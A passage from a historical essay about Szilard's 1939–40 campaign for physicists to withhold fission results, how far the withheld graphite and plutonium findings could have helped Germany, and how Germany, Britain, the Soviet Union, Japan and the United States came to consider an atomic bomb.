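After September 1939 scientists in Britain, France and Germany withheld fission papers, while those in the United States and the Soviet Union went on publishing much as before. Szilard hoped the new Uranium Committee would address this. He suggested to Briggs that young physicists who gave up publications should get extra pay, because they had no reputation yet and were being asked to sacrifice more than established physicists. The committee did nothing. In late April 1940 an admiral who attended one of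 its meetings suggested that the scientists might censor themselves.

In February 1940 Szilard finished a paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and graphite, and Weart reports that he asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing it. Szilard tells it rather differently in a draft memoir, *America 1938 through November 1940*. He writes that he had heard nothing from the government for months and decided on "drastic action". He sent in the paper and took a copy to Einstein, who wrote a letter saying that it would appear in due course if the government wasn't interested. The Uranium Committee then met again and asked Szilard to defer publication. The two accounts are compatible, but in Szilard's he was using the threat of publication to speed up American research.

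Szilard persuaded others one at a time. In late April Herbert Anderson held back his doctoral thesis on neutron absorption, which was already in proof. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the graphite measurement, Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram took Szilard's side and Fermi complied. Louis Turner agreed to delay his paper on the element later named plutonium after Szilard hinted at an official secrecy policy that did not yet exist.

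Self-censorship failed when authors did not recognise that their results were dangerous. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made the element that decays into plutonium. They had not connected their work with fission, so they had no reason to withhold it. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication. To catch such papers, someone other than the author would have to review them before they were published.

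Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard and Wigner, was already arranging this. He had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, and proposed a committee to control publication. *The Smyth Report* dates the proposal to April 1940. The resulting Reference Committee covered every field of possible military interest, and Breit chaired its uranium subcommittee, whose members included Briggs, Pegram and Wigner. Breit wrote to the journal editors on his own initiative, and they sent him papers they had doubts about. He usually circulated each paper among the members, then told the editors whether to print it. Sensitive papers went only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the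 authors' public spirit.

This was close to what Weisskopf had proposed to Halban. The arrangement was still voluntary, but within weeks it covered all American fission research. Several things had changed since 1939. The Americans no longer had to trust the physicists in Paris, because the French had stopped publishing and their army was collapsing. Breit could write as the chairman of a subcommittee of a national body, while Szilard had been a guest at Columbia without a job. The war had also changed people's minds. Lawrence told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure.

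MIRI says Szilard's secrecy effort "largely ended" with Joliot-Curie's refusal. That is true of the international pact, but the papers on graphite and plutonium, and Szilard's own on reactors, all date from the following year. Wellerstein told Grace that the campaign was probably Szilard's most important contribution, because it got physicists thinking concretely about security and led to lasting institutions. Government secrecy under civilians replaced review by the journals, and military secrecy followed when the Army took over. The physicists who began the secrecy expected it to be temporary, and even the Army's planners thought most of it would end soon after the war.

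## What the withheld results changed

Two of the results that American physicists withheld in 1940 could plausibly have helped Germany: Fermi's finding that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, and Turner's suggestion that a reactor would produce a new material for bombs. Whether withholding them mattered depends on what the Germans already knew and what they could have done with the rest. Historians can check much of this, because an American mission recovered nearly 400 secret German reports at the end of the war.

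### Graphite

A good moderator needs a small capture cross section, which measures how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons and is expressed in millibarns. Fermi and Anderson measured carbon's at 3.0 millibarns in April 1940 and withheld the figure. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg got 7.5 and concluded that carbon was hardly usable. Germany relied on heavy water instead, most of it from a single plant in occupied Norway, and never had enough for a working reactor.

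Weart thought the war might conceivably have gone differently if Fermi had published, because the Germans might not have given up on carbon. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German project, also blamed Bothe, saying in 1967 that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled the measurement. The historian Mark Walker challenged Heisenberg's accounts of the project, but the story of Bothe's mistake survived.

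Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the German reports and recalculated the experiment. Bothe and Jensen had built a sphere of Siemens graphite 110 cm across, with a neutron source at the centre. They measured the diffusion length *L*, which describes how far slow neutrons spread before the graphite absorbs them, and used it to calculate the capture cross section:

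*σ*ₐ = 1 / (3*N*²*σ*ₛ*L*²).

Here *N* is the number of atoms per unit of volume and *σ*ₛ is the scattering cross section, a measure of how readily carbon deflects neutrons. Bothe and Fermi used an old value for *σ*ₛ that was about a fifth too low, which made Bothe's answer of 9.2 millibarns too high.

That figure included absorption by impurities in the graphite. To correct for them, Bothe and Jensen burned some of the graphite, measured how strongly the ash absorbed neutrons, and subtracted 1.7 millibarns. But one of the impurities was boron, which absorbs neutrons extremely well, and much of it escapes when graphite burns. They therefore attributed the lost boron's absorption to the carbon. Air gaps did not cause the error, since Park and colleagues calculated that even 1% of air would have more than doubled the graphite's apparent absorption.

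| Material | Source of the figure | Capture cross section (millibarns) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon | Heisenberg's estimate, 1939 | 3.0 |
| Pure carbon | Fermi and Anderson, April 1940 | 3.0 |
| Pure carbon | Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | 7.5 |
| Pure carbon | Met Lab, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Pure carbon | Park and colleagues, from modern data | 3.2 |
| Siemens graphite | Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | 9.2 |
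| Siemens graphite | Park and colleagues' correction | 7.7 |
| Graphite made for Fermi's first reactor | Park and colleagues' correction | 4.1 |

Bothe was trying to check Heisenberg's estimate. If he had known that Fermi had measured the same value, he would have had good reason to suspect his graphite. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist in Göttingen, found the boron anyway in April 1941. But the German Army circulated reports only to people it thought needed them, so Bothe, who most needed the correction, apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. An American journal article might have reached him.

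The Army itself knew that Bothe's sample had contained boron. Its reviewers acknowledged this in February 1942 but still rejected carbon, because they considered it practically impossible to make anything purer. Park and colleagues think the reviewers were right. Even the corrected figure for Siemens graphite, 7.7 millibarns, is just below 7.8, the limit above which the German theorist Karl-Heinz Höcker had calculated that a carbon reactor could not work.

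Purer graphite was hard to get because heating drives off most other impurities but not boron. The manufacturer has to start with coke that contains little boron. American physicists found such coke, made from unusually pure petroleum, in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of every kind. Hanle and his colleague Georg Joos had found in 1940 that carbon made from sugar contained almost no boron. But coke was the only economical raw material for large quantities of graphite, and Fermi's first reactor used about 350 tonnes.

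Cost may also have favoured heavy water more directly. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, point out that Germany did not pay for deliveries from occupied countries, and they think this probably mattered a lot to the Army. They date the Army's choice of heavy water to May 1940 but also say it was based on Bothe's measurement, which he made eight months later. The later date seems more likely, because in June 1940 Bothe was still recommending that the Germans build a carbon reactor immediately. In that case, Fermi's result could have come in time to influence the decision.

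Soviet physicists published data on moderators, which the Germans apparently ignored. Some people conclude that the silence can't have mattered much, but that follows only if the Soviet data included a figure for carbon as good as Fermi's. The data may not have included one, since Weart says that Soviet physicists did not seriously consider carbon at first either.

Publication would probably have corrected a German misunderstanding some months earlier, but it would not have supplied better coke. It would not have made carbon the obvious choice either, because Höcker had assumed 3 millibarns, the same value Fermi measured, and still found that heavy water would multiply neutrons about ten times as well. The best argument for secrecy is that publishing Fermi's figure might have started a serious search for purer carbon in 1940, when the Army was still willing to wait for results. But any Germans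 who tried to confirm the figure might have failed. Park and colleagues think Fermi got so close to the true value only because of errors in his method, and the Met Lab got a much higher figure when it repeated the measurement.

The secrecy also hurt the Allies. According to Weart, the French physicists were still committed to heavy water when they escaped to England in 1940, and the British followed them in thinking carbon an unlikely choice. He thinks the Columbia measurement could have changed their minds too.

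### Plutonium

Weart calls Turner's paper, "Atomic Energy from U238", a prescription for the easiest route to a bomb, although Turner did not realise this. Weart thinks it could have given the Germans an essential clue. But most of that clue was already in the paper that McMillan and Abelson published in June 1940, which showed that element 93, neptunium, decays into a very long-lived element 94, plutonium.

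German physicists read McMillan and Abelson's paper. Heisenberg's colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had independently thought of making a bomb from element 93, which could not have worked because the element decays too quickly. Popp and colleagues say that he learned of this mistake from the paper, and that anyone who knew Bohr's theory of fission could then have inferred that element 94 would behave much like uranium-235. The Americans therefore gave Germany real help by failing to censor the paper.

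The Germans did very little with it. In February 1942 the Army's reviewers wrote hopefully about explosives made from element 94 in the introduction and conclusion of their report, but the technical part, which drew on 140 secret reports, contained no work on the subject. Their only source for the idea was von Weizsäcker's recollection of the American paper. Fritz Houtermans, a physicist outside the main German project, outlined a reactor for producing plutonium in August 1941, but nothing came of that either.

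Historians disagree about how hard the Germans tried to make plutonium. Walker writes that nobody tried harder than Otto Hahn to make small samples of it. Popp and colleagues reply that Hahn could not have succeeded, however much he wanted to. His neutron sources could produce only trillionths of a gram, and plutonium decays so slowly that he could not have detected such a small amount by its radioactivity. The Berkeley chemists had a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles and can produce far more neutrons. Germany had no suitable cyclotron in operation, and German physicists did not use the captured cyclotrons in Paris and Copenhagen to make plutonium.

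Since McMillan and Abelson's paper did not start a German plutonium project, Turner's might not have done so either. But Turner's would have been harder to overlook because it stated the application outright. An Army officer who could not have inferred anything from a series of radioactive decays could have understood that a common material might be turned into fuel for a chain reaction. Turner's paper would also have appeared around the middle of 1940, which Popp and colleagues think was about the latest Germany could have started an aggressive project and still had a small chance of building a few plutonium bombs.

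Later American results may have been even more valuable. By the end of May 1941 the Berkeley group had shown that slow neutrons split plutonium even more readily than uranium-235. Nine months later the German reviewers wrote that they could not yet reliably assess the prospects of a plutonium explosive. The Berkeley measurement would have removed one of their main doubts. Szilard did not withhold it himself, but the review system he had helped start covered such results.

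### The overall effect on Germany

Withholding Szilard's own paper, on how to build a reactor, probably mattered less to Germany. Weart thinks publishing it would have greatly stimulated reactor work in various countries, but Heisenberg had already written a theory of reactors for the German Army by December 1939.

The Frisch–Peierls memorandum would probably have been the most useful document for Germany, and the British kept it secret without any prompting from Szilard. Popp and colleagues consider the lack of a German equivalent the greatest obstacle to a German bomb programme. Nobody gave the Army a sound explanation of how a bomb would work, so its officers had no basis for deciding to build one. The other secrets therefore look less important, since neither good graphite nor plutonium would have produced a weapon unless someone also decided to make one.

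Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed Germany in expectation but may have made little difference. The German reports fit both parts of that verdict, though MIRI notes that nobody had separately vetted her conclusions. In 1940 nobody in New York could have known that Siemens graphite contained too much boron or that the German Army would neglect plutonium. Given what they knew, a few physicists were right to give up some credit for a few years to remove a small chance of helping Hitler get the bomb, even if the Germans would have failed anyway.

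### Silence as a signal

The censorship also led a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, to conclude that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb. In 1940, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, Flerov looked through foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh to see how other physicists had responded. He found no response, and no new papers on fission, even from the leading Western researchers. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet project.

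Flerov was right, and he could reach his conclusion because the censorship was so thorough. When Szilard persuaded one author at a time, outsiders had little to notice. Once Breit's committee controlled the whole field, it kept individual results out of print, but outsiders could infer from the lack of papers that there was something worth hiding. The committee did let harmless papers through. A steadier supply of them might have disguised the gap, though the physicists who could have written them were increasingly busy with secret work.

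The letter may not have had much effect. By the time Flerov wrote, Soviet spies had already obtained British reports on the bomb, which were much better evidence than a gap in the journals. The Soviet response was also slow and small. According to Ord, the programme reached a moderate level of political commitment only in 1943, when it had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The gap in the journals may have made the spies' reports more believable, but it's hard to argue that the Soviet Union would have remained ignorant of the bomb without Flerov's letter.

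Allied physicists made the same kind of inference about Germany, where some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays appeared during the war. Peierls followed the German journals for the first few years and found no sign of a crash programme. Popp and colleagues report that Soviet scientists reached a similar conclusion from a book on cosmic rays that Heisenberg had published. Both conclusions were right, but neither side could be sure, because published research could reassure a rival only if the rival believed that nothing was being hidden. When German physicists published a paper on uranium in 1944 that suggested they were far behind, Oppenheimer warned that it might be a deliberate deception.

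### The secrecy that remained

The institutions that grew out of self-censorship long outlasted the contest with Germany, and they are why Wellerstein ranks the campaign above everything else Szilard did. *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023) discusses Wellerstein's later history of American nuclear secrecy. Falcone notes that the American government had almost no framework for secrecy until the 1940s and improvised one. Wellerstein calls the result a "regime", meaning the ideas, activities and organisations that together determine who may know what. It survived the end of the Cold War largely intact.

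Szilard probably deserves only modest credit or blame for this regime. The Army would have imposed its own secrecy on a bomb project in 1942 whether or not physicists had started censoring themselves in 1940. His campaign mattered more in the two years before that, when the government left secrecy to the scientists. It also gave physicists some practice in judging which results were dangerous, which may have made the later controls easier to accept.

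The kind of information kept secret also changed. Szilard had tried to protect a few numbers and ideas that other good physicists could find on their own, so he could only hope to delay them. By 1945 the most valuable secrets concerned engineering and manufacturing. Wellerstein argues that public attention to basic physics and high-level decisions helped to keep those details hidden. This kind of secrecy can last longer, but the legal scholar Sudha Setty, another contributor to the roundtable, notes that officials have also used nuclear secrecy to cover up inefficiency and failures, including at plants that seriously harmed people and the environment.

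Bush was already worried about permanent secrecy in September 1945. In a letter to President Truman, which Wellerstein quoted to Grace, he argued that the United States could not keep scientific knowledge from Russia without also keeping it from most American scientists. If both countries worked in secret and spied on each other, he expected Russia to learn more about American research than the United States learned about Russia's. He wanted scientific exchange as a step towards international control, because he feared that secrecy would leave each country guessing at the other's progress on bombs.

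## Who else saw the bomb coming: Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan

By the end of 1940 officials in Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan had all heard that uranium might yield a bomb. To build one, a government had to recognise that a bomb was possible, then judge that somebody could make one before the war ended, and finally commit industry to the work. Each person who could persuade a government to take one of these steps mattered more when few others could have done so.

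### Germany

In the spring of 1939 the idea reached the German government by several routes. At Göttingen, Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk on fission as a source of energy, and his professor, Georg Joos, reported it to the education ministry. In Hamburg, the physical chemist Paul Harteck, who advised the Army on explosives, wrote to the War Office with his assistant Wilhelm Groth. They predicted an explosive many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones and wrote that the first country to use it would have "an unsurpassable advantage over others". Lit Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* quotes their letter. Nikolaus Riehl, who worked for a company that traded in uranium, approached the Army a little later.

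The Army may not have needed any of them. According to *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023), the Army's head of research, Erich Schumann, told his staff to collect everything published on fission as soon as the Paris group reported neutrons in March. Harteck and Groth were therefore easy to replace.

Harteck didn't act out of fear either. When an interviewer asked him in 1967 why he had written, he said that pure science got no support in Germany and that "The War Office had the money and so we went to them." The historian Horst Kant, in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (2002), calls this opportunistic but typical. Some physicists would have told armies about fission even if none had been afraid.

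Abraham Esau, who was responsible for physics at the Reich Research Council, called a meeting of experts on 29 April 1939. (Popp and de Klerk date it to 24 April, but Kant gives that as the date of Harteck's letter.) The experts set up a research group nicknamed the Uranium Club, and Esau obtained some uranium and a ban on exporting its compounds. Ord writes that a secret project in the War Office followed immediately, but Kant found that the Army seemed uninterested at first. Harteck waited four months for a reply. The Army opened a nuclear section under the physicist Kurt Diebner on 15 June, before Einstein signed his letter to Roosevelt, and took over Esau's project around the outbreak of war. Popp and de Klerk call Diebner's section the world's first military office for nuclear power.

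The German public could also read about the subject. In June 1939 Siegfried Flügge, a physicist at Hahn's institute, published an article on nuclear energy in a leading science journal, and a newspaper printed a simpler version that summer. Flügge compared a chain reaction in uranium to a volcanic eruption, though the explosion he described, in natural uranium, is impossible. Popp and de Klerk find it surprising that no Nazi leader showed interest in an atomic bomb until June 1942.

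Heisenberg joined the project in late September 1939, and the Army asked him to work out how uranium could release energy. In his report of 6 December he wrote that enriching uranium-235 was the only way to make explosives several powers of ten stronger than the strongest available, and that the uranium-235 would have to be almost pure. The Army had this in writing three months before Frisch and Peierls told the British. But Popp and colleagues point out that the passage fills about half a page of a 42-page report on reactors, and Heisenberg didn't calculate how much uranium-235 a bomb would need.

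Scholars disagree about how well Heisenberg understood the bomb. He reasoned that even a little uranium-238 would capture neutrons as they slowed down. This is a serious problem in a reactor, but in a bomb fast neutrons cause fissions before they slow down. Popp and de Klerk therefore think he reached a correct conclusion through faulty reasoning and did not realize that a bomb needs fast neutrons. Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, reply that only fast neutrons matter in almost pure uranium-235, and that he knew this. They also show that he could have derived a critical mass from formulas scattered through his report, though they agree that he never presented one to the Army.

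Heisenberg was in British custody when Hiroshima was bombed in August 1945. That day he explained the bomb to Hahn with a rough argument that implied it needed tons of uranium-235. Eight days later he gave a lecture with a much better theory and a critical radius of 6.2 centimetres. Popp and de Klerk take the first attempt as proof that he had never done the calculation, while Meyer and Schwarz think he was simplifying for a chemist. His conduct fits both readings, and on either one he needed about a week at most to work out the better theory. Germany therefore had at least one physicist who could have written something like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum if he had set out to.

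Some physicists in Germany were still thinking about slow neutrons. According to an account that Meyer and Schwarz quote, Paul Müller, a young theorist in Berlin, described a uranium explosive in the spring of 1940 that contained water to slow the neutrons. Frisch and Peierls had just explained to the British why such a bomb would fail.

Von Weizsäcker proposed a bomb made from element 93 in a memorandum of 17 July 1940. Ord counts this as the German discovery of the plutonium route, although plutonium is element 94. The memorandum came two months after Turner's suggestion, and British physicists worked out the theory in early 1941. Physicists in the United States, Germany and Britain thus arrived at much the same idea within a year. The Soviet Union instead learned of plutonium from its spies in 1943.

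By 1942 Germany had a small, scattered bomb project. Kant estimates that it had 70 to 100 scientists, and Popp and de Klerk count 22 institutes in 12 cities. Kant thinks Harteck was the only one of the scientists who recognised how much industry a bomb would require. The Army gave up the project in 1942 after concluding that it would not produce a bomb during the war.

### Britain

Thomson had warned the British government about uranium in the spring of 1939, but the case for a bomb was weak until Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum in March 1940. Most physicists had assumed that a bomb would use slow neutrons, because these split uranium-235 most readily. Bohr believed that such a reaction would shut itself down once the material reached a few thousand degrees.

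Frisch and Peierls calculated that in a bomb using slow neutrons, the chain reaction would take at least a ten-thousandth of a second to grow by a factor of about 2.7. The bomb would burst after releasing only about as much energy as an ordinary explosive. In nearly pure uranium-235, however, the neutrons would not need slowing, so the reaction would grow that much in about four billionths of a second, or 25,000 times as fast. Much of the uranium could then split before the bomb blew apart.

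They then worked out how large the piece of uranium had to be. A neutron travels some average distance *λ* before it hits a nucleus. With 2.3 neutrons per fission, Frisch and Peierls found that gains and losses balance at a radius of

*r* = 0.8*λ*, where *λ* = 1 / (*Nσ*).

Here *N* is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and *σ* is the cross section for fission rather than capture. They took *σ* to be 10⁻²³ square centimetres. This gives a *λ* of 2.6 centimetres and a critical radius of 2.1 centimetres. The critical sphere would be about the size of a golf ball and weigh 600 grams.

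Nobody had measured *σ* for fast neutrons in uranium-235, so Frisch and Peierls argued from theory that almost every collision would cause a fission. The critical radius is inversely proportional to *σ*, and the mass grows with the cube of the radius, so halving *σ* makes the critical mass eight times as large. Dividing their value by 2.5 would have raised the critical mass from 600 grams to more than 9 kilograms.

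They also had to show that somebody could obtain the uranium-235. They recommended thermal diffusion, in which a uranium gas fills the gap between a hot and a cold surface and the lighter isotope drifts towards the hot one. They estimated that about 100,000 tubes, each a metre and a half long, would produce 100 grams a day. This was wrong too. Harteck and Groth tried the method in Germany with help from its inventor, Klaus Clusius. According to Popp and colleagues, the two men found that it separated uranium much less well than expected and dropped it in the autumn of 1941.

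Frisch and Peierls pointed out that all the theoretical data behind their idea were already published, so Germany might well be working on the weapon. But they thought it equally possible that nobody there had yet connected isotope separation with a bomb, and they urged the government to keep even rumours of the connection secret. According to Popp and colleagues, the two men apparently did the work in a few days. Few others had the idea because hardly anybody had asked how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. Separating the isotopes in quantity had seemed so impractical that the question looked pointless.

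The British government set up the MAUD Committee in the spring of 1940 to find out whether Frisch and Peierls were right. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported the following July that its members had begun "with more skepticism than belief" but now considered a uranium bomb practicable and likely to be decisive in the war. They described a bomb containing about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235, in which a gun would fire two pieces of the metal together, producing an explosion as destructive as 1,800 tons of TNT. To illustrate the damage, they cited the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship at Halifax, Nova Scotia, which destroyed almost everything within three-quarters of a mile.

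The committee rejected thermal diffusion in favour of pumping uranium gas through very fine gauze. It estimated that a plant costing about £5 million could produce a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, enough for three bombs a month. It expected the material for the first bomb by the end of 1943, based on advice from industrial firms. The members admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, since a piece below the critical size cannot explode. They still recommended going ahead, and thought the effort worthwhile even if the war ended before a bomb was ready, because no nation would want to be without such a weapon.

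The committee knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water. It also warned that its own approach would be likely to occur to "any capable physicist". This was a sensible assumption about an enemy, but it was mostly wrong about what physicists had done by July 1941.

The report's cost estimate was also far too low. At the wartime exchange rate, £5 million was about $20 million, while the American plant that used the same method cost almost $480 million by Ord's figures. The plants differed in size and design, so the comparison is rough, but the committee's estimate was probably too low by a factor of more than ten. Britain continued its research under the code name Tube Alloys but did not build the factory during the war.

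### The Soviet Union and Japan

The Soviet physicist Lev Landau mentioned the idea of a neutron chain reaction to Peierls before anyone knew of fission. Ord dates the official Soviet programme to 1939. In Leningrad, Yuli Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich spent 1939 and 1940 calculating under what conditions uranium could sustain a chain reaction. They found that natural uranium mixed with ordinary water would not sustain one.

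The Soviet physicists considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, and in 1940 they concluded that any such reactor would need enriched uranium. They had no practical way to enrich it, so reactors seemed out of reach. They had overlooked a better arrangement, with the uranium in separate lumps, in which most neutrons leave a lump quickly, slow down in the moderator, and only then meet uranium again. Szilard had thought of this in July 1939. Ord reports that the Soviet team found it almost at once in 1943, after its spies learned that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium.

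The Soviet physicists did better on the bomb itself. According to Ord, they were the only team besides the British that definitely worked out independently that a bomb needed fast neutrons. The Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a Uranium Commission in July 1940 to coordinate research and find ore, which was scarce. When Germany invaded in June 1941, the government moved its physicists to more urgent work. Flerov wrote to Stalin in 1942 because the uranium research had stopped.

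In Japan, an Army officer raised the possibility of a bomb without urging from refugees or worried scientists. Takeo Yasuda, who directed the Army's aviation research institute, followed foreign work on fission, and in April 1940 he asked one of his officers, Tatsusaburo Suzuki, to look into its military uses. In October, Suzuki reported that a bomb was possible and that Japan might be able to find enough uranium. Yasuda took the matter to Riken, a research institute in Tokyo, where the physicist Yoshio Nishina, who had studied with Bohr, began a project in 1941.

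Ord says that the Japanese effort quickly grew to about 100 researchers, roughly the size of the German one. Popp and de Klerk count two cyclotrons operating in Japan in 1939, which made it better equipped than Germany in that respect. But Japan had very little uranium. In 1942 the Japanese Navy convened a committee of physicists, chaired by Nishina, which decided that a bomb was possible in principle but that even the United States would probably not make one during the war.

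### Why knowing about a bomb was not enough

In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated that a chain reaction would need about 44 tons of uranium, more than any aircraft could have carried. The Paris group applied for a patent on an explosive the same month, and Popp and colleagues find some of its ideas entirely valid. The group proposed keeping the material in separate pieces until detonation and surrounding it with a heavy casing. But they didn't propose enriching the uranium, and they wanted to add hydrogen to slow the neutrons, so the device would not have worked as a bomb.

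Estimates of the critical mass changed greatly over the next two years. The last column of the table shows how long a plant with the output Frisch and Peierls expected, 100 grams a day, would need to produce one critical mass.

| Estimate | Material | Critical mass | Time at 100 g a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrin, 1939 | Natural uranium | 44 tons | No separation needed |
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | Uranium-235 | 600 g ("about one pound") | 6 days |
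| MAUD report, 1941 | Uranium-235 | About 10 kg | 100 days |
| Modern value, without a casing | Uranium-235 | About 50 kg | 500 days |

Frisch and Peierls considered a different material from Perrin's, rather than simply correcting his arithmetic. His object was the size of a small building's foundations, while theirs would fit in a hand. If they had started with the correct 50 kilograms, their plant would have needed well over a year to make enough for one bomb. The British government might still have investigated, but the memorandum would have been much less alarming. By the time the MAUD Committee raised the figure to 10 kilograms, it had experiments and a design for a factory to support its case.

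But a good estimate did not always lead to a project. In February 1942 the German Army's reviewers guessed that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive. That range includes the modern value for uranium-235 and was a better guess than the British one. The Army still withdrew because it had no quick way to produce the material.

Ord compares the decision to pursue a bomb to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only a high enough bid wins anything. A government that spent half the cost of a bomb would get no bomb, and before 1945 nobody knew whether one would cost millions or billions. A few dozen scientists cost very little, so a government could sensibly pay for them even if a bomb was only a possibility. Germany and Japan did so but did not go on to build the factories, which required much more confidence.

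That confidence was partly misplaced. Popp and colleagues think Germany could not have built a uranium bomb during the war, whatever it had decided, so Heisenberg was right to call it unachievable there. The MAUD Committee was right that a bomb was practicable, but only for a country that could afford many times the committee's estimate. An accurate estimate in 1941 might have discouraged the British.

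The order in which governments took an interest is a poor guide to which of them succeeded. Ord judges that Germany reached a moderate level of political commitment in 1939, Britain in 1940 and Japan in 1941, while the United States relied on a badly run committee. But the United States spent about $15 million even in those slow years. The German project cost about 10 million marks over the whole war, or $2 million to $4 million depending on the exchange rate.

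### Credit and blame

| Country | Recognised the possibility | Judged a bomb feasible in wartime | Committed industry by the end of 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | April 1939: Joos, Harteck and Groth alert officials | No | No |
| Britain | Spring 1939: Thomson; March 1940: Frisch and Peierls identify a workable bomb | Yes, in the MAUD report of July 1941 | No, apart from development work |
| Soviet Union | 1939–1940: Khariton, Zeldovich and others | No; the invasion interrupted the work | No |
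| Japan | April 1940: Yasuda | No | No |
| United States | 1939: Szilard, Fermi and others | Yes, in 1941, with British help | Yes, in 1942 |

Nobody deserves much credit or blame for recognising that fission might lead to a bomb. Officials in all five countries had heard of the possibility within about a year and a half of the discovery, from physicists who wanted money as well as those who were afraid. This part of the history would have been almost the same without Szilard in 1939.

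Frisch and Peierls were much harder to replace. The Soviet team also saw the need for fast neutrons but could not act on it. In the United States, Popp and colleagues report, a scientific committee was still writing about slow-neutron bombs in May 1941. Lawrence suggested a fast-neutron bomb that July, sixteen months after the Frisch-Peierls memorandum. He may not have thought of it independently, since American scientists had been attending MAUD meetings. Without Frisch and Peierls, somebody else would presumably have made the calculation eventually, but perhaps too late for a bomb to be ready before Japan surrendered. They may therefore bear more responsibility for the bomb's use in 1945 than for its existence in, say, 1950.

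Frisch was probably wrong to think that German scientists had made the same discovery, though he had no way to check.

Only the United States committed its industry to building a bomb during the war. It had the money and the engineers, and enemy bombers could not reach its factories. These advantages did not depend on anyone's foresight, but somebody still had to persuade the government to use them. Anyone who holds Szilard largely responsible for the bomb would have to show that he led the government to decide sooner.

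## The Einstein–Szilard letter and the start of the American project

The main evidence that Szilard hastened the American decision is the letter to Roosevelt that Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. It began as a plan to write to Belgium. In early July Szilard's calculations made a reactor of uranium and graphite look very promising, and he and Wigner worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Szilard remembered that Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians, so he and Wigner drove to Long Island, where Einstein was on holiday, to ask for his help.

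In *America 1938 through November 1940*, Szilard says that Einstein had not heard of the chain reaction but saw its implications very quickly. Earlier that year, according to *Between Pacifism and Nuclear Energy (1930-1955)* (2007), Einstein had told an interviewer that the results on splitting uranium did not yet justify hopes of using the energy. Einstein didn't want to bother the Belgian queen but agreed to write to a Belgian official. Wigner suggested sending a copy to the State Department and giving it two weeks to object.

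Szilard was uneasy about this plan and asked Gustav Stolper, a refugee who had published an economic journal in Berlin, how to approach the American government. Stolper sent him to Sachs, who told him not to bother with government departments and offered to take a letter to Roosevelt himself. Szilard went back to Long Island, this time with Teller driving, and Einstein agreed to write to the President. Szilard drafted a short version and a long one because he did not know how much the President would read, and Einstein chose the long one.

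### What the letter asked for

In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) wrote that physicists would almost certainly achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium in the immediate future, generating vast amounts of power. He called extremely powerful bombs "conceivable – though much less certain". One such bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, but it might be too heavy for an aircraft. People pictured the bomb this way before Frisch and Peierls.

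The letter's requests were modest. Einstein suggested that Roosevelt choose someone he trusted to stay in touch with the physicists, perhaps in an unofficial role. This person would keep government departments informed and recommend action, especially on securing uranium ore. They would also speed up the experiments by finding private donors and perhaps enlisting industrial laboratories. The letter ended with two signs of German interest. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines, and an institute in Berlin was repeating some of the American work.

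Roosevelt could have granted every request in Einstein's letter without starting a weapons programme. Einstein did not ask the government to build a bomb, and he did not mention separating uranium-235. He also did not ask for secrecy, although Szilard had campaigned for it all spring.

The Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* calls the passage about donors a backhanded request for funding. Szilard's memoir supports a more literal reading, that he and his friends wanted the government's blessing to help them raise money from foundations. They needed the help. When Szilard asked Union Carbide that October to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite, the company offered only to sell him some.

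The Navy had not helped much either. Fermi had explained fission to a group of naval officers on 17 March 1939. Reed (2020) writes in *Piles of piles* that the Navy then gave Columbia $1,500, but neither Szilard nor *The Smyth Report* mentions any money. In July a Navy adviser, Ross Gunn, told Szilard that the Navy had almost no way to support such research.

### Sachs and the President

Sachs insisted on seeing Roosevelt in person, with enough time to explain the subject, but the outbreak of war made this difficult. By the end of September Szilard, Wigner and Teller had decided to give him two more weeks before trying somebody else. Sachs met Roosevelt on 11 October.

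The Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) says Sachs gave Roosevelt his own summary, which began with power and medicine and ended with bombs, but the Library of Congress says he read the letter aloud and added comments. Roosevelt supposedly answered that Sachs wanted to make sure the Nazis didn't blow them up, and told an aide to act. On 19 October, Roosevelt wrote to Einstein that he had convened a board to investigate uranium thoroughly (*President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939).

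### The Uranium Committee and its $6,000

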